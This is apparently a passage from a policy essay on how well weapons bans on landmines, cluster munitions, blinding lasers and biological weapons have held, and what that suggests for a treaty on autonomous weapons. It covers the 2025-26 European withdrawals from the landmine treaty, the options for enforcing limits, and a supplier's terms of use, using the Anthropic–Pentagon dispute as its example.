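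Countries that saw a greater need for mines ignored the treaty. Myanmar's armed forces have laid them every year since the Monitor began publishing in 1999, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Factory-made antipersonnel mines killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020. Casualties from all mines and unexploded munitions reached 6,929 in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). That total is a poor measure of the treaty's effect because it includes casualties from home-made mines and old shells.

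Cluster munitions show a similar split. By 2022 members of the treaty banning them had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared stocks, including 178 million small bombs, and nobody had reported any member using them since 2008. The ban also affected a company in the United States, which had rejected it. Textron, the last American manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs because approval for foreign sales had become hard to get.

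But the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) lists nine countries where new use in 2025 and 2026 is believed or suspected to have left unexploded bombs. Three of them, Afghanistan, Lebanon and Mali, belong to the convention. Joining stops a country from using the weapon itself, but others can still use it there.

### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia and said they were responding to its invasion of Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Lithuania had also become the first country to leave the cluster-munitions convention, in March 2025.

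The landmine treaty doesn't let a country withdraw while it is fighting a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow that either. They could do little more, and the Monitor has found signs that Ukraine is using mines.

The treaty still has 162 members, since Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined as the five were leaving. But the countries that left are among those most likely to have to fight off an invasion, while Tonga has never needed mines for its defence. The ban held for these European countries only until they felt unsafe.

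This hurts the prospects of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Four of the five, and Ukraine, abstained in the General Assembly's 2024 vote on these weapons. They would probably be slow to join a ban that Russia rejected, so an outside treaty might lack both the largest powers and the smaller countries with the most immediate use for such weapons.

### Blinding lasers and biological weapons

Two older bans took effect without inspectors, and their results could hardly be more different.

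The ICRC (2026) cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use becomes widespread. A Chinese company was already offering a blinding laser for sale that year, but no army is known to have fielded such weapons on any scale since. The ban is narrow, and armies may still use lasers that dazzle people briefly.

The protocol on blinding laser weapons is weak evidence that a treaty would hold without the major powers, because all five permanent members of the Security Council joined it. They gave up little military capability by joining, since a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead.

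The Soviet Union also joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

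The convention lets a member take a complaint to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Public disgust at germ warfare didn't stop the Soviet programme either, though it gave officials another reason to hide it.

### Where autonomous weapons fit

Military value, stigma and ease of hiding explain much of the difference between these cases. The ratings below are rough judgements.

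| Weapon | Military value | Stigma | Ease of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel landmines | Modest for most armies, high for a country facing invasion | Strong | Stocks are easy to hide, minefields are not |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Strong | Easy to build in secret, but victims' injuries would point to their use |
| Biological weapons | High, in the view of Soviet leaders | Very strong | Easy, since vaccine plants use similar equipment |
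| Autonomous weapons that target people | High and rising | Strong | Very easy, since the difference may be only software |
| Other autonomous weapons | High | Weak | Easy to hide how long and how far they search |

Stigma alone is not enough to sustain a ban. Military value seems to matter most, because it explains why the laser ban held and why the landmine ban lost members when Russia became more threatening. When a government wants a weapon it has renounced, whether it leaves the treaty or cheats depends on how easily it can hide the weapon. Poland couldn't mine its border in secret, so it had to leave the landmine treaty openly, while the Soviet Union could hide its weapons laboratories and remain in the Biological Weapons Convention.

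As with blinding lasers, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could still come before armies use them widely. But their military value is much closer to that of landmines on a threatened border. Deen reports that Hegseth has said drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Pilots steer most of those drones, but jamming gives both armies a reason to let software take over.

An antipersonnel mine also attacks whoever sets it off, without an operator choosing the victim, and most governments have already given up these mines for humanitarian reasons. But a mine is a distinct object that an army can count and destroy. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace group that took part in the campaign, calls autonomous weapons a far more challenging case because the technology is no longer limited to a few weapon systems.

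### Who could enforce a rule

Members of an outside treaty could not demand that the United States or Russia follow the treaty's limits on search time or its ban on targeting people. Members could still hold either country responsible for breaking humanitarian law. Often no court can hear such a claim, but an injured state can take countermeasures, such as suspending obligations it owes to the offender.

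The International Criminal Court can try a soldier from a country that hasn't joined it for a war crime committed on a member's territory, and Ukraine became a member in 2025. Someone would still have to arrest the suspect. A new weapons treaty wouldn't automatically add a war crime to the court's list. In 2017 the court's members agreed to add the use of biological weapons and blinding lasers, for countries that accept the change, but they didn't add landmines. Prosecutors could more easily charge a commander with deliberately attacking civilians, which is a crime whatever the weapon.

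Members can also pass national laws that punish their own soldiers, companies and citizens for violations. The landmine treaty requires this, yet Landmine Monitor found that more than 50 of the treaty's members lacked adequate laws. Such laws on autonomous weapons would matter most in countries whose engineers write targeting software for foreign customers.

Export controls can affect armies outside the treaty, because a country that makes a part can refuse to sell it to them. These controls work well when few countries make the part, as with advanced chips, but badly for the cameras, motors and small processors in a cheap drone. Many of those parts come from China and are also sold for civilian use. If China stayed out of the treaty, its members would have little control over them.

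Every defence ministry can set conditions on what it buys, such as requiring a munition to keep a sealed record of each attack or refusing any model with a profile for targeting people. If enough ministries did the same, manufacturers might find it cheaper to build one version for all buyers. But the United States and China can each sustain a production line with their own orders, so the pressure would mainly affect firms in smaller countries that depend on exports.

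**Suppliers' terms of use.** A company can restrict what an army does with its product even when no treaty applies. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, which was using its AI model, Claude. It refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the weapons partly because it thought current models were too unreliable. The Pentagon wanted access for any lawful use and argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate.

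In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a firm out of defence work. Anthropic challenged this in court. Almost immediately, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included protections on the same subjects.

So a supplier can refuse a major power, which no treaty member can do on the supplier's behalf. But refusing is costly, and it works only if the customer can't go to a competitor. It also leaves the decision to unelected executives, who may change their minds. An army that runs an openly downloadable model on its own computers doesn't need a supplier's continued permission. Limits in contracts could be more effective if a treaty required all companies in member countries to include the same ones, because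 a firm that refused would then be less likely to lose the business to a rival.

### A strong treaty without them, or a weak one with them

Opponents of leaving the CCW can point out that the landmine treaty's humanitarian gains came largely from countries that had mines and were willing to give them up. The governments with the most to give up on autonomous weapons would stay out of a separate treaty. A hundred countries could renounce people-hunting drones they don't have, and no battlefield would change. They would also have used up the diplomatic effort that might have won modest limits from the United States and Russia, and they might leave the treaty themselves at the first serious threat.

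Supporters can reply that most of the world's armies belong to neither country, and that many will soon be able to buy these weapons cheaply. If a ban took effect first, they would only have to refrain from buying, which is far easier than destroying 55 million mines. Later governments could also join the ban. China and France both joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, more than two decades after it opened for signature in 1968.

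Landmines also allow a direct comparison between a ban and weaker rules, because the CCW's restrictions on mine use remained in force alongside the ban. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted those restrictions, but Russia has still mined vast areas of Ukraine. Joining the weaker agreement therefore didn't restrain a major power much either, while the ban at least led most other countries to destroy their stockpiles.

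The same arrangement is possible for autonomous weapons. Governments could keep drafting in the CCW until 2028 while preparing an outside treaty, with a host, a core group and a text ready if Russia or the United States blocks a protocol. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) warns that "ban or bust" thinking hides points on which states already agree. Some of those points could go into a CCW text that the major powers would accept, and the ban on targeting people could go into the outside treaty. Waiting is risky because by 2028 more armies may depend on weapons that target people, and the Baltic states have shown how hard it is to hold a country to a ban on a weapon it thinks it needs to survive.
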